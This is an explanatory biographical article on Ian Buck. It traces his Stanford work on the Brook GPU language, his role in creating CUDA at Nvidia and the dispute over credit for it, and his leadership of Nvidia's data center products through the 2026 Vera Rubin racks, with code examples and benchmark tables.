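# Ian Buck: from Stanford graphics research to Nvidia's data center business

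## Graphics research at Stanford and the Brook language

Ian Buck is a computer scientist and vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing at the chip company Nvidia, where he runs the business with large data centers and supercomputing sites. As a doctoral student at Stanford University in the early 2000s, he led development of Brook, a language that let people use graphics chips for calculations unrelated to graphics. At Nvidia, he then led the creation of CUDA, the company's own platform for the same purpose.

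### Computing by drawing pictures

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that runs the same small program on many pieces of data at once. Video games created the market for it. A game sends the GPU a scene made of triangles, and the GPU calculates where the corners (vertices) of each triangle fall on the screen, which pixels the triangle covers and what color each of those pixels should be. Early consumer chips did this in fixed circuits. Around 2000, manufacturers began to let programmers replace parts of the sequence with a shader, a small program that the GPU runs for each vertex or pixel. *Fast Calculation of the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram Using Graphics Processing Units* (2010), an astronomy paper, identifies the first such chip as Nvidia's GeForce 3 of March 2001, which had one vertex shader unit and four pixel shader units. The following year Nvidia's rival ATI released its R300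 series, which had more units and added two features crucial for scientists, floating-point arithmetic and loops.

In an interview excerpted in NVIDIA's *Inside the Programming Evolution of GPU Computing*, Buck recalled that the first shaders had only four instructions, maybe eight. But they ran on a million pixels, sixty times a second, and Buck's group at Stanford noticed that matrix multiplication and other linear algebra would fit the same pattern.

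Programmers could give a GPU work only through a graphics library, which handled textures, triangles and pixels. To move a million particles forward by one step of time, for example, a researcher could follow the method in *A Toolkit for Computation on GPUs*, a March 2004 book chapter by Buck and Purcell. The programmer stored the particles' positions and velocities in textures, the images that games normally wrap around objects, and wrote a pixel shader that computed a particle's new position instead of a color. The programmer then told the GPU to draw a rectangle with one pixel per particle. The GPU ran the shader once per pixel, and the resulting image was a table of new positions. Researchers came to call this kind of work general-purpose computing on GPUs, or GPGPU.

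They put up with having to present their computations as graphics work because the chips were fast. Buck and Purcell compared a 3 GHz Pentium 4, a leading desktop processor of the day, with Nvidia's GeForce FX 5900 Ultra. The Pentium could in theory do about 6 billion floating-point multiplications a second, while a shader on the Nvidia card did more than 20 billion. Peak memory bandwidth was 25.3 gigabytes a second on the card and 5.96 on the Pentium. The gap was also growing, since game buyers paid for a faster GPU every few months.

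### From Princeton to GPU ray tracing

Buck earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Princeton in 1999. While there, he tried simulating fluids and heat convection on the graphics hardware of a Silicon Graphics workstation, but he recalled in Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview* that the machine was too limited to demonstrate the idea convincingly. He then did doctoral work at Stanford under the graphics professor Pat Hanrahan.

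The first Stanford papers, from 2000 and 2001, were about rendering across clusters of PCs. Cheap single-chip graphics had made 3D images commonplace, but one card could fill only one screen's worth of pixels, and its link to the host computer limited its performance. *A Stream Processing Approach to Interactive Graphics on Clusters of Workstations* (Humphreys, 2002) describes both problems. Greg Humphreys, Buck and others built WireGL to solve them. This driver took the drawing commands of an unmodified program and sent them over a network to many PCs, each of which could draw one tile of a large display.

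According to a popular story, Buck built a machine at Stanford that played the shooting game Quake across several projectors. The story is plausible, since WireGL could certainly have driven such a display, but Buck's CV does not list the machine, though it is detailed enough to include a working Nintendo console of Buck's own design.

According to his CV, Buck worked at Nvidia as a systems engineer from November 2000 to September 2001, partly on speeding up the company's version of OpenGL, the standard library of drawing commands. It also lists an Nvidia graduate fellowship.

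In 2002 Tim Purcell, Buck, Bill Mark and Hanrahan published a paper on ray tracing with programmable graphics hardware. Ray tracing makes an image by following the paths of individual light rays through a scene. GPUs drew triangles, so tracing rays on one was evidence that it could run an algorithm its designers had not planned for. Buck spent the summer of 2003 as an intern at Microsoft Research, looking at GPU versions of handwriting and speech recognition.

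By then many people had shown that particular calculations ran well on a GPU. Buck told Tom's Hardware that they lacked a good way to think about the chip as a computer, and that moving an application onto it took "a PhD in computer graphics". C-like shading languages such as Nvidia's Cg and Microsoft's HLSL spared programmers from writing assembly code, but a Cg program was still written in terms of vertices and pixels. *Stream Programming Environments* (Hanrahan, 2004), a set of workshop slides, distinguished between mapping an application to graphics primitives and mapping it to a parallel computer. Brook was for programmers who wanted to do the latter.

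### How Brook worked

Brook added a few constructs to the C language. The most basic is the stream, a collection of data elements that can all be processed independently. A stream looks like a C array, but the main program cannot change individual elements. It can only copy a whole block of data in with one command and copy results out with another. Stanford University's *Brook Language*, the project's manual, strictly limits access in this way because the restriction leaves the compiler free to spread the work out.

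The second construct is the kernel, a function that the GPU applies to every element of a stream in parallel. Here is a small one, which multiplies each element of one stream by a fixed number and adds the matching element of another:

```
kernel void scale_add(float k, float x<>, float y<>, out float r<>) {
    r = k * x + y;
}
```

The angle brackets mark streams, and `out` marks the stream that receives the results. The code has no loop, but if `x` and `y` hold a million elements each, the body runs a million times, once per pair, with the same `k`. No run can use another run's results, so the order does not matter and the GPU can do many at once. A kernel can also take an ordinary array as an input and read from any position in it, which programmers call a gather.

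To run a kernel on a graphics card, the Brook compiler first translated it into Cg or HLSL. A shader compiler from Nvidia or Microsoft turned that into shader assembly code, which the graphics driver mapped onto the chip's instructions, as *N-Body Simulations on GPUs* (2007) describes. The streams became textures. In the main program, the compiler replaced the kernel's definition with a series of calls to Brook's runtime library. Stanford University's *BRT* lists these calls, which passed in each input stream and the constants, named the output, and then ran the kernel by drawing the rectangle. The compiled program carried several versions of each kernel, including one for the ordinary processor, so the same source code could run on cards from either manufacturer or without a graphics card.

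Kernels produce one output for each element, so Brook also provided reductions for computing a single value, such as a total. The programmer wrote a function that combined two values into one, and the system applied it repeatedly until one value remained. The function had to give the same answer whatever the order or grouping, so sums, products and maximums were allowed but subtraction was not. The compiler was not guaranteed to check this, and an invalid reduction gave an undefined result.

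To sum 1,048,576 (2^20) numbers, which fill a 1,024 by 1,024 texture, an ordinary processor adds them one after another in a loop. A GPU adds them in pairs in the first pass and writes 524,288 partial sums to a smaller texture. Each later pass halves the count again, leaving one number after twenty passes. The GPU does the same 1,048,575 additions as the loop, but half of them happen in the first pass, where none depends on any other. Combining more values at a time reduces the number of passes. Buck and Purcell gave a shader that finds the largest of four values at a time, so it finds the maximum of a texture of the same size in ten passes.

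### What Brook could not do well

GPUs handled sorting much worse than summing. Buck and Purcell calculated that the sorting method best suited to the GPU needed 210 passes for the same million elements, more than the fastest cards of 2004 could complete in real time. They advised that a good sorting routine on the CPU would often be the better choice, unless the data had to stay on the card anyway.

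The most important gap was scatter, or writing to a memory address that the program computes as it runs. A pixel shader can read from anywhere in a texture but can write only to its own pixel, which rules out the obvious way of doing some ordinary jobs. To count how many people in a list were born in each year, for example, a programmer would normally add one to the counter for each person's birth year, but a kernel cannot write to those counters. Brook offered scatter as a separate operator outside kernels, but programmers could not use it in the middle of a calculation.

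Other limits came from the hardware. Mackenzie (2005), in slides for a workshop on embedded computing, listed the lack of integers and local storage, a penalty for branches, and so much startup overhead that the chip needed a data set of thousands of elements to reach half its full speed. *N-Body Simulations on GPUs* adds that a shader could contain at most 512 instructions on ATI cards and 1,024 on Nvidia's. Results were also slow to return, because the connection of the time sent data to the card at eight times its basic rate but returned it at only the basic rate. This could cancel out any time the GPU had saved.

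*PyCUDA and PyOpenCL* (2009) calls Brook's constraints on data access "rather severe" and attributes them to the hardware of the time. Buck gave Tom's Hardware much the same account, saying that the memory model had forced programmers to fit their algorithms to a limited pattern of access and that loosening this restriction was one of the first things he set out to do with CUDA.

### The 2004 measurements

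The project released its source code in December 2003, and Hanrahan counted more than 6,300 downloads over the next eight months. The main paper, *Brook for GPUs*, by Buck, Foley, Horn, Sugerman, Fatahalian, Houston and Hanrahan, came out in August 2004 at SIGGRAPH, the leading computer graphics conference. It tested the system on five programs. Two were standard linear algebra routines: SAXPY, which does what the kernel above does, and SGEMV, which multiplies a matrix by a vector. The others were image segmentation, ray tracing and the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which splits a signal into its frequencies.

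"Brook for GPUs" reported that the Brook versions ran about as fast as hand-written GPU code and up to seven times faster than the same programs on a CPU. The comparison with hand-written code is arguably more important, because it meant that programmers could ignore the graphics machinery with little loss of speed.

"Up to seven times" is a best case, and the results varied a lot between programs. Michalakes (2007), in *Review of Stream Computing on Graphics Hardware*, reviewed the benchmarks in Buck's thesis and was surprised that no GPU version of the FFT beat the host processor. Michalakes thought this was partly to Buck's credit, because the processor ran a strong FFT that searched through many known methods and picked whichever made best use of the processor's caches, the small fast memories next to its arithmetic units. Hanrahan's slides show that the processor also ran tuned libraries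 from Intel and others in the remaining tests. According to the slides, the ATI cards computed with 24-bit numbers and the Intel chip with 32-bit ones, so part of ATI's speed came from lower precision.

The caches probably explain a good deal of the pattern. Hanrahan gave the Pentium 4 a peak of 6 gigabytes a second from main memory and 44 from its nearest cache. For Nvidia's GeForce 6800 the figures were 36 from memory and only 21 from cache. A program that reads each number once, does some arithmetic and moves on should therefore favor the GPU, while one that keeps returning to the same numbers may well favor the processor. Multiplying two matrices is a program of the second kind. Fatahalian, Sugerman and Hanrahan measured it in a separate 2004 study, and Hanrahan's slides give the results:

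| Chip | Time (seconds) | Billions of operations per second | Share of the chip's arithmetic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Pentium 4 | 0.289 | 7.78 | 64.8% |
| Nvidia 5900 Ultra | 0.713 | 3.01 | 7.5% |
| ATI 9800 XT | 0.445 | 4.83 | 18.5% |
| Nvidia 6800 Ultra | 0.232 | 9.25 | 17.3% |
| ATI X800 XT (prerelease) | 0.188 | 11.40 | 17.9% |

The two older GPUs were slower than the Pentium and the two newer ones were faster, but all four left more than 80% of their arithmetic power idle while they waited for data. Hanrahan blamed the chips' architecture, not the programming model. The Brook group called the relevant quantity arithmetic intensity, the amount of computation a program does for each piece of data it moves. One of the language's two stated aims was to encourage programmers to raise it, and the other was parallelism.

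### Merrimac

That concern with moving data came in part from Merrimac, also known as the Stanford Streaming Supercomputer, a research design led by William Dally, then a Stanford professor. Dally, Hanrahan, Buck and eight colleagues based their 2003 paper, *Merrimac*, on the observation that arithmetic units are cheap but memory bandwidth is expensive. If a program consists of streams passing through kernels, the results of one kernel can stay in registers close to the arithmetic units until the next kernel needs them. They estimated that this would cut memory traffic by a factor of ten or more, so the same bandwidth could supply ten times as many units.

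Hanrahan's slides describe a node with 128 arithmetic units that runs at 128 gigaflops (billions of floating-point operations a second), with 16 nodes to a board and 32 boards to a cabinet. According to Stanford University (2004), 8,192 such nodes would make a petaflop machine (a million billion operations a second), and the group was writing Merrimac's first applications in Brook.

Brook was a language for stream machines, and its two targets were the GPU and the Merrimac supercomputer. Buck is the sole author of *Brook Specification v0.2*, which defines the language, and he also wrote a software simulator for Merrimac. The GPU version left out most of the full language's stream operators because graphics hardware could not run them efficiently. But the GPU had one large advantage over Merrimac, as Hanrahan told the 2004 workshop, because a $50 parallel computer was already shipping inside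 every PC. Buck later said that ideas from Merrimac influenced how GPUs could improve at general computing. Dally later became Nvidia's chief scientist.

*Parallel Programming Models for Heterogeneous Many-Cores* (2020), a survey, treats Brook as an origin of GPGPU programming and finds many of Brook's features in later systems. That seems fair if it refers to the programming model, but Brook was not the first general computation on a GPU. Buck and his colleagues cited earlier GPU work on linear algebra, Fourier transforms and cloud simulation. AMD, which bought ATI in 2006, used a descendant of Brook for a time as the programming model for its chips.

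### The date of the thesis

Nvidia has said that Buck joined the company in 2004 after completing the PhD, but the date of the thesis conflicts with that order. A research catalog lists *Stream computing on graphics hardware* (Buck, 2006) as a Stanford dissertation from 2006, and Michalakes gives the month as September. In August 2005, a chart of GPU speeds in *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2005) still credited "Ian Buck, Stanford University".

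In the Tom's Hardware interview, Buck recalled starting CUDA "while completing my research at Stanford" and joining Nvidia for that project in 2005. Nvidia elsewhere says Buck brought the Brook work to the company in 2004. Buck probably joined Nvidia in 2004 or 2005 with the dissertation unfinished and submitted it a year or two later, when the work on CUDA was well under way.

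## Building CUDA at Nvidia

Buck told Tom's Hardware that Nvidia already supported the Stanford research and saw how changes to the hardware could help it. When he joined Nvidia to start CUDA, he said, the team was "just myself and one other engineer", whom he did not name.

Nvidia announced CUDA in November 2006 together with the GeForce 8800, the first graphics card that could run it. The company released the first public toolkit, for Windows and Linux, in February 2007. Buck describes his job in these years as GPU computing software manager, in charge of the CUDA toolkit, compiler, libraries, driver and performance analysis team. He still held that post in early 2008. By the Tom's Hardware interview, around 2009, he was software director for GPU computing and also set the direction for languages and compilers.

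### What CUDA changed from Brook

The main early description of CUDA is *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, Buck and colleagues, 2008), which calls it a minimal extension of C and C++. The programmer writes an ordinary program for the main processor, and that program calls kernels on the GPU.

Brook had kernels too, but each run of a Brook kernel could write only to its own place in the output stream. In CUDA, each run is a thread with its own number, which it uses to calculate which data to read and where to put the result. A thread can read or write any address in the card's main memory.

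This removes Brook's problem with scatter. In the birth-year count, each thread can take one person and add one to the right counter. However, two threads may update the same counter at once. If both read 41 and both write 42, the count misses a person. CUDA prevents this with an atomic operation, which reads, adds and writes in one step that no other thread can interrupt. The original GeForce 8800 did not have this feature. Nickolls (2008), in *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA on Manycore GPUs*, a talk at Stanford, listed atomic operations as a feature of a later version of the chip.

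The other large change was the thread block, a group of up to 512 threads that run together. Threads in a block can exchange data through shared memory, a small, fast memory on the chip. They can also wait for one another at a barrier, a point in the code that no thread may pass until all of them have reached it. A kernel normally runs across many blocks, which together form a grid.

Threads in different blocks cannot wait for each other this way, and the program must work whatever order the blocks run in. This restriction lets one compiled program run on GPUs of very different sizes. A larger chip runs more blocks at once, and the programmer does not have to know which chip the customer owns.

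Buck told Tom's Hardware that the looser memory rules, along with a few other improvements, let Nvidia implement "full C language semantics" on the GPU. That was not quite true in 2008. Nickolls and colleagues wrote that a kernel could not use recursion, where a function calls itself, because each of tens of thousands of threads would need memory to track its calls. A kernel also could not start another kernel.

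### A worked example

Suppose a program has two lists of 1,000,000 numbers, x and y, and has to replace each y with a·x + y, where a is a fixed number. An ordinary C program would use a loop that runs a million times. Nickolls and colleagues use the same calculation as their first example, with 256 threads in each block. In CUDA it looks like this:

```
__global__ void scale_add(float a, float *x, float *y, int count) {
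    int element = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (element < count)
        y[element] = a * x[element] + y[element];
}

scale_add<<<3907, 256>>>(a, x, y, 1000000);
```

The word `__global__` marks the function as a kernel. The last line starts the kernel, and the triple angle brackets give the number of blocks and the number of threads in each.

One million divided by 256 is 3,906.25, so the program needs 3,907 blocks. The first line of the kernel computes each thread's element number by multiplying the block number by 256 and adding the thread's number within the block. Numbering starts at zero, so thread 5 of block 2 handles element 517.

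The 3,907 blocks contain 1,000,192 threads, 192 more than there are elements. The extra threads are all in the last block, alongside 64 that have work to do. The test `if (element < count)` stops the extra threads from writing past the end of the list.

In Brook, the kernel is the `scale_add` function shown earlier, which has no index and no test. The main program around it would be:

```
float xs<1000, 1000>;
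float ys<1000, 1000>;
float rs<1000, 1000>;

streamRead(xs, x);
streamRead(ys, y);
scale_add(a, xs, ys, rs);
streamWrite(rs, y);
```

The three declarations create streams of a million elements each, arranged in a square because Brook stored streams in textures. The next two lines copy the data in, the fourth runs the kernel on every element, and the last copies the results out. The program needs a third stream for the results because, according to Stanford's Brook manual, a kernel may not write to its inputs, whereas the CUDA version overwrites y.

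For this job, Brook is arguably the nicer language. The programmer never chooses a block size or calculates an index, and cannot write to the wrong element by mistake. The extra detail CUDA requires is useful when threads need to cooperate or write to less predictable locations.

CUDA programs also have to copy data between the computer's memory and the card's, though the example above leaves those lines out. At four bytes per number, the program would copy 8 megabytes to the card for the two lists and 4 megabytes back for the result, but do only two million arithmetic operations. The copying would take far longer than the arithmetic, so neither version would be worth running on its own. The GPU is useful here only if x and y are already on the card and stay there for further work.

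### Adding up numbers with shared memory

Summing a list shows what thread blocks are for. Brook needed twenty passes to sum 1,048,576 numbers by adding them in pairs, and it wrote the results to a texture after each pass.

In the CUDA method that Nickolls and colleagues describe, each block of 256 threads first loads 256 numbers into its shared memory. Then 128 of the threads each add a second number to their own, which leaves 128 partial sums. Next 64 threads do the same, then 32, and after eight steps one thread holds the total for the block. A barrier after each step prevents threads from reading a partial sum before another thread has finished writing it. The list needs 4,096 blocks, and each adds its total to a single running total with an atomic operation, so the whole sum takes one kernel call.

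The first GeForce 8800 lacked atomic operations, but the program could run the kernel again on the 4,096 block totals to get 16 numbers, and a third time to get one. Three runs is still far fewer than twenty, and most of the intermediate results stay on the chip, which was also the aim of Merrimac's designers.

The programmer has to manage shared memory by hand, whereas an ordinary processor's cache works automatically. The gain from shared memory also depends on the problem. Another of the paper's examples multiplies a vector by a matrix of mostly zeros. Several threads in a block need the same values from the vector, so they keep part of it in shared memory. This made the program about 20% faster on matrices derived from 3D surfaces.

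### The chip underneath

CUDA needed a new GPU design, which Nvidia called Tesla. Nvidia also used that name as a brand for data center GPUs. The design kept the graphics functions, but its processor cores could run either shaders or CUDA threads.

The GeForce 8800 had 128 cores running at 1.5 GHz, arranged in groups of eight called multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor had 16 kilobytes of shared memory and could hold up to 768 threads at a time. Eight cores cannot execute that many threads at once, but most threads spend much of their time waiting. Reading from the card's main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles, and in the meantime the multiprocessor works on other threads, switching between them without delay.

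In the example with a million elements, three blocks of 256 threads fill a multiprocessor. The GeForce 8800 has 16 multiprocessors, so it can hold 48 blocks at once and needs the equivalent of about 82 full loads to run all 3,907 blocks. The smallest CUDA chips of the time held only 768 threads, so they would need about 1,303 loads, but they could run the same compiled program.

The hardware executes threads in groups of 32, called warps, and all threads in a warp carry out the same instruction together. If an `if` statement splits them between two branches, the warp runs both branches in turn, with some threads switched off each time. Earlier GPUs had the same problem with wider groups, so branches slowed them more. In the million-element example, the branch causes no such slowdown because the 64 working threads in the last block fill exactly two warps and the 192 idle ones fill six.

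Similarly, CUDA programmers can access memory any way they wish, as Buck said, and still get a correct answer, but the pattern affects speed. When neighboring threads read neighboring addresses, as they do in the example, the chip can combine their requests into a few large ones. Reading from scattered addresses prevents this and slows the program down.

### Who created CUDA?

Nvidia calls Buck the "Inventor of CUDA" in its company biography, and AIwire (2025) calls him its architect. Fortune's short profile, *Ian Buck*, credits him with creating CUDA after he joined Nvidia in 2004, but it adds little independent evidence because much of it closely follows the company biography. Other accounts name two original authors, Buck and John Nickolls.

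Nickolls was Nvidia's director of architecture for GPU computing. He had co-founded MasPar, a company that built computers with thousands of small processors, and had worked at Sun Microsystems and Broadcom. He is the first author of the 2008 paper on CUDA, followed by Buck, Michael Garland of Nvidia and Kevin Skadron of the University of Virginia. According to some histories, Nvidia paired Buck with Nickolls in 2004. Nickolls may therefore be the "one other engineer" in Buck's account, but it could well have been someone else, because Buck was describing the start of a software team and Nickolls ran architecture.

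Part of the disagreement comes from the name CUDA, which covers a programming language, the compiler and other software that make it work, and sometimes the design of the chip.

Buck has the strongest claim to credit for the CUDA language. He had already designed Brook, and CUDA took from it the idea of a C program that calls parallel kernels. He described CUDA's looser memory rules as a deliberate revision of Brook's. But Brook had nothing like CUDA's grids of independent thread blocks.

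Nvidia applied for a patent on such grids on November 1, 2006, the month it announced CUDA. The application, *Methods for scalably exploiting parallelism in a parallel processing system*, lists Nickolls and Lew as inventors, not Buck. A patent names only the people behind its particular claims, so Buck may still have helped shape the idea, but the application is hard to reconcile with his being the sole inventor.

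Buck's team was responsible for the compiler, but we can't tell from a manager's title who wrote it. There is better evidence of who worked on the layer between the compiler and the chip. Nvidia's compiler translates a kernel into instructions for a virtual GPU, and the driver then translates those into instructions for the real one, so Nvidia can change its chips without breaking old programs. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists a patent on this virtual instruction set, granted in November 2012, with Buck, Nickolls and several other engineers as inventors.

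Others deserve most of the credit for the chip. Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues wrote *NVIDIA Tesla*, the paper on its architecture, and Buck is not an author. Nickolls also presented the project's hardware and programming model at the Hot Chips conference in 2007, under the title *GPU Parallel Computing Architecture and CUDA Programming Model*.

The record supports calling Buck the founder and leader of CUDA's software effort. "Inventor of CUDA" is fair shorthand for that role, but it overstates his contribution if CUDA includes the thread hierarchy and the hardware, to which Nickolls contributed at least as much as Buck did.

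### Paying for CUDA before it had a market

Nvidia put CUDA support in its ordinary gaming cards as well as in special products for scientists. Some of the new design helped games, since the same cores ran the shaders. But barriers and unrestricted writes to memory did little for the games of 2006, and they took up space on every chip. Nvidia also paid for the compiler, the libraries and the people who maintained them, and it gave the software away.

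At first, Nvidia had little sign that customers would pay for any of this. In February 2008, Nickolls told the Stanford audience that Nvidia had shipped more than 50 million GPUs that could run CUDA and was shipping another million a week. He put the number of CUDA developers in the tens of thousands, which is very roughly one for every thousand GPUs. He said that demand from PC gamers drove the chips' performance.

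The history of parallel computing was also discouraging. Claremont Review of Books describes Nvidia's earlier decision to build parallel graphics chips in the days of the game Quake as a huge risk, because so many parallel computing companies in Silicon Valley had already failed. MasPar, Nickolls's old company, had left the hardware business in the 1990s. Nvidia had an advantage over such companies because gamers would buy its chips even if no one wrote scientific programs for them.

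Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, explained the strategy in a 2023 commencement speech at National Taiwan University. Developers would not write CUDA programs without a large number of cards to run them on, and customers would not buy cards for programs that did not exist. Nvidia used its gaming cards to solve this problem. Huang said that the added cost was very high, that profits suffered for years and that shareholders were skeptical. The financial crisis and a costly defect in Nvidia's laptop chips also hurt profits in that period, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage CUDA caused.

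Buck's explanation was more about the technology. He told Tom's Hardware that the GPU was a mass-market chip, already in everyone's PC, and that its speed was growing far faster than the CPU's. He wondered what a PC could do with several orders of magnitude more computing power, and listed the sciences, computer vision, data mining and AI among the fields that might benefit. He was describing his motivation as a researcher at Stanford, though, not Nvidia's reasons for investing in the technology.

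Early users' results gave Nvidia some reason to continue. Nickolls and colleagues reported that a program for reconstructing MRI scans ran 263 times faster on the GPU, molecular dynamics 10 to 100 times faster, and gravity simulations 50 to 250 times faster. They compared the GPU with programs running on serial CPUs, which makes its advantage look larger. In his talk, Nickolls said a gravity simulation ran at 1 billion operations a second on a standard PC and more than 300 billion on a GeForce 8800 GTX. But the Pentium 4 in Hanrahan's 2004 tests had reached 7.78 billion on matrix multiplication. Gravity simulations use slower operations, such as square roots, so the two PC figures are not directly comparable, but carefully tuning the PC program would probably have narrowed the gap considerably.

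A more modest result in the same talk may be a better guide. Acceleware, a company that simulated electromagnetic fields such as those around a cell phone, measured one GPU at 11 times the speed of a 3.2 GHz Core 2 Duo, two at 22 times and four at 45 times. An 11-fold speedup from a single graphics card was still a strong reason for an engineer to try CUDA.

CUDA was also easier to learn than earlier GPU programming. The University of Virginia taught it for three weeks in an undergraduate course, and after three lectures students could write a correct program for sorting data into clusters.

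## Running Nvidia's data center business

### Titles and responsibilities

By April 2018 Buck was running Nvidia's Tesla accelerated computing business, which sold GPUs for data centers, as well as its software. The trade journalist Timothy Prickett Morgan, who interviewed him that month, called Tesla one of the fastest-growing and most profitable products in the company's history in *The Buck Stops* (2018). An undated profile on The Org, a site that publishes company organization charts, gives Buck's title as vice president of accelerated computing and the size of his unit as $2 billion. The profile is probably from about the same time, since Nvidia reported data center revenue of $1.93 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2018.

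On June 4, 2025, a Bank of America analyst still introduced Buck to investors as head of accelerated computing. The transcript, *NVIDIA at Bank of America Global Technology Conference* (2025), describes the job as covering all hardware and software product lines for GPU computing, marketing, and support for outside developers. Fortune's profile from the same year calls him vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, and AIwire used both descriptions that August. Nvidia used the newer hyperscale title in an announcement on November 16, 2026. The overlap suggests that his title changed more than his job did.

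In its biography of Buck, Nvidia also calls him head of product for hyperscale AI. He manages the hardware and software that companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI use to develop and run their models, and he works with governments on national supercomputers.

A speaker biography for a Google Cloud conference goes further and says Buck leads Nvidia's whole data center business. That is a fair description of his role in the products, but none of these biographies says he runs sales, chip engineering or manufacturing. Nvidia also has an unusually flat organization. Dozens of executives reported directly to chief executive Jensen Huang, and several of them shared responsibility for the data center business.

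On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, up 110% from a year earlier. At that rate, the company takes in more data center revenue in two days than it did in all of fiscal 2018. Blackwood (2026) calculated in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that data centers brought in about 93% of the quarter's sales.

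Nvidia splits the figure by type of customer. Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centers, accounted for $60.1 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Revenue from this second group grew 195% in a year, which implies growth of about 71% for hyperscalers.

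There is no public figure for the revenue Buck is responsible for. Although his title contains the word "hyperscale", the $60.1 billion does not measure that revenue, because his products also go to national laboratories and to AI clouds such as CoreWeave, which Nvidia probably counts in the second group.

### From cards to racks

Nvidia's first data center product was a GPU on a card, which universities and laboratories put into ordinary servers. Whether the card was worth the money depended on the program. Morgan told Buck that some readers had seen their simulations run three times faster on servers that cost three times as much. Buck agreed that it was "a wash" for such programs.

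Buck concentrated on the programs that mattered most. Nvidia's surveys had found that 15 applications used about 70% of the processing time at supercomputing centers. Across a set of scientific programs, he said, a server with four of Nvidia's Volta GPUs was on average 20 times faster than one with two of Intel's best processors. Morgan guessed that the GPU server cost $60,000 and the Intel server $15,000, and concluded that the GPU server gave 6.7 times the performance per dollar, but those prices give a factor of five.

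By then Nvidia was designing for a different kind of customer, one that trained neural networks. Training means adjusting a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over a huge set of examples. Buck explained that most researchers split this work among GPUs by giving each one a full copy of the network and a different batch of examples, then merging the results. Researchers could also divide the network itself, putting some layers on one GPU and some on the next, but this required the GPUs to exchange far more data.

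Nvidia built the DGX-2 for both methods. The server's twelve switch chips connected each of its 16 GPUs to all the others through NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed link. Buck said that work on hardware and software had cut the training time for Fairseq, a translation program, from 15 days to 1.5 days within six months.

In 2018 Buck said that Nvidia was "not trying to corner the market" in servers and would leave most of it to companies such as Dell and IBM. NVLink did not extend beyond the server's case at the time, and he was content to rely on Mellanox, a networking company that Nvidia bought in 2020, for connections between servers. By 2025 NVLink connected 72 GPUs across a rack, and Buck told AIwire that the data center was "the new unit of computing".

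### The Vera Rubin NVL72

Nvidia's main data center product in late 2026 is a rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72, named after the astronomer. It contains 72 Rubin GPUs, the 36 Vera CPUs that manage them, and built-in networking. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* lists it as entirely liquid-cooled, with water that can enter at 45°C.

The table compares the rack with its predecessor. The rack's figures come from Hashrate Index, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. Its predecessor's figures come from a slide deck by Nvidia (2025). An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.

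| | Grace Blackwell rack (2025) | Vera Rubin NVL72 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 |
| CPU cores | 2,592 | 3,168 |
| Inference speed with 4-bit numbers | 1.1 exaflops | 3.6 exaflops |
| GPU memory | 20 terabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
| GPU memory bandwidth | 576 terabytes a second | 1,600 terabytes a second |
| NVLink bandwidth | 130 terabytes a second | 260 terabytes a second |

The rack is rated at 2.5 exaflops for training, and its CPUs have another 54 terabytes of memory. Arithmetic speed more than tripled in a generation while the amount of GPU memory barely changed.

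In a March 2026 press session transcribed in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026), Buck explained why Nvidia packs the GPUs so tightly. Within a rack, more than 5,000 copper cables carry the NVLink signals. Copper is cheap and uses little power but works only over short distances, so the GPUs have to be close together, and chips packed that densely need liquid cooling. Optical fiber would reach further, but it needs a laser transceiver at each end.

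Buck also explained why an AI data center needs fast CPUs. A model that is learning to write code produces a program, and a CPU has to run that program and score it before training can continue. If the CPU is slow, the much more expensive GPUs sit idle. "I'm not going to skimp on the CPU side," he said of a data center that might cost $30 billion.

The NVL72 is one of five kinds of rack in the Vera Rubin platform. The others hold CPUs, storage, Ethernet switches and inference chips based on technology from the startup Groq. In November 2026 Nvidia announced a rack of 192 Vera CPUs for scientific programs that do not run on GPUs. Buck had told Morgan in 2018 that some programs would stay on ordinary processors for years.

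Blackwood reported that NVL72 racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius by the November results. Nvidia gave no shipment count or average price.

### Why inference is hard

Buck has said in several interviews that inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers, is "wickedly hard". Training may use 100,000 GPUs for one job, which can make inference look easier by comparison. At the Bank of America conference, Buck described training as one giant problem of scale and reliability, and inference as "a myriad of optimizations".

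One is the precision of the numbers. A GPU works faster when each number uses fewer bits, and the speeds in the table assume four. But four bits can represent only 16 values, so engineers have to find which parts of a model stay accurate at four bits and leave the rest at eight or 16.

Memory causes another difficulty. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the GPU must read parameters from memory. Buck said that R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 38 billion of them for each token. At four bits per parameter, the whole model fills about 336 gigabytes, more than one Rubin GPU can hold, so serving even a single user requires at least two.

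Those GPUs would be almost idle. Each parameter takes up half a byte and is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes four operations for every byte read. By the table's figures, the Vera Rubin rack can do 2,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so with one user about 99.8% of its arithmetic capacity would go unused. This is a more extreme form of the arithmetic intensity problem that the Brook group described in 2004.

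The usual remedy is to answer many users at once, so that the GPU reads each parameter once for all of them. That makes tokens cheaper, but each user waits longer. In a keynote covered in Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit*, Buck said that operators have to balance response time against total output, model size and energy use. The best balance is different for a chatbot than for a program that works overnight.

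Many current models consist of hundreds of separate parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. This reduces the arithmetic, but different users need different experts, which may be on different GPUs. Buck gave this as the reason NVLink has to be so fast.

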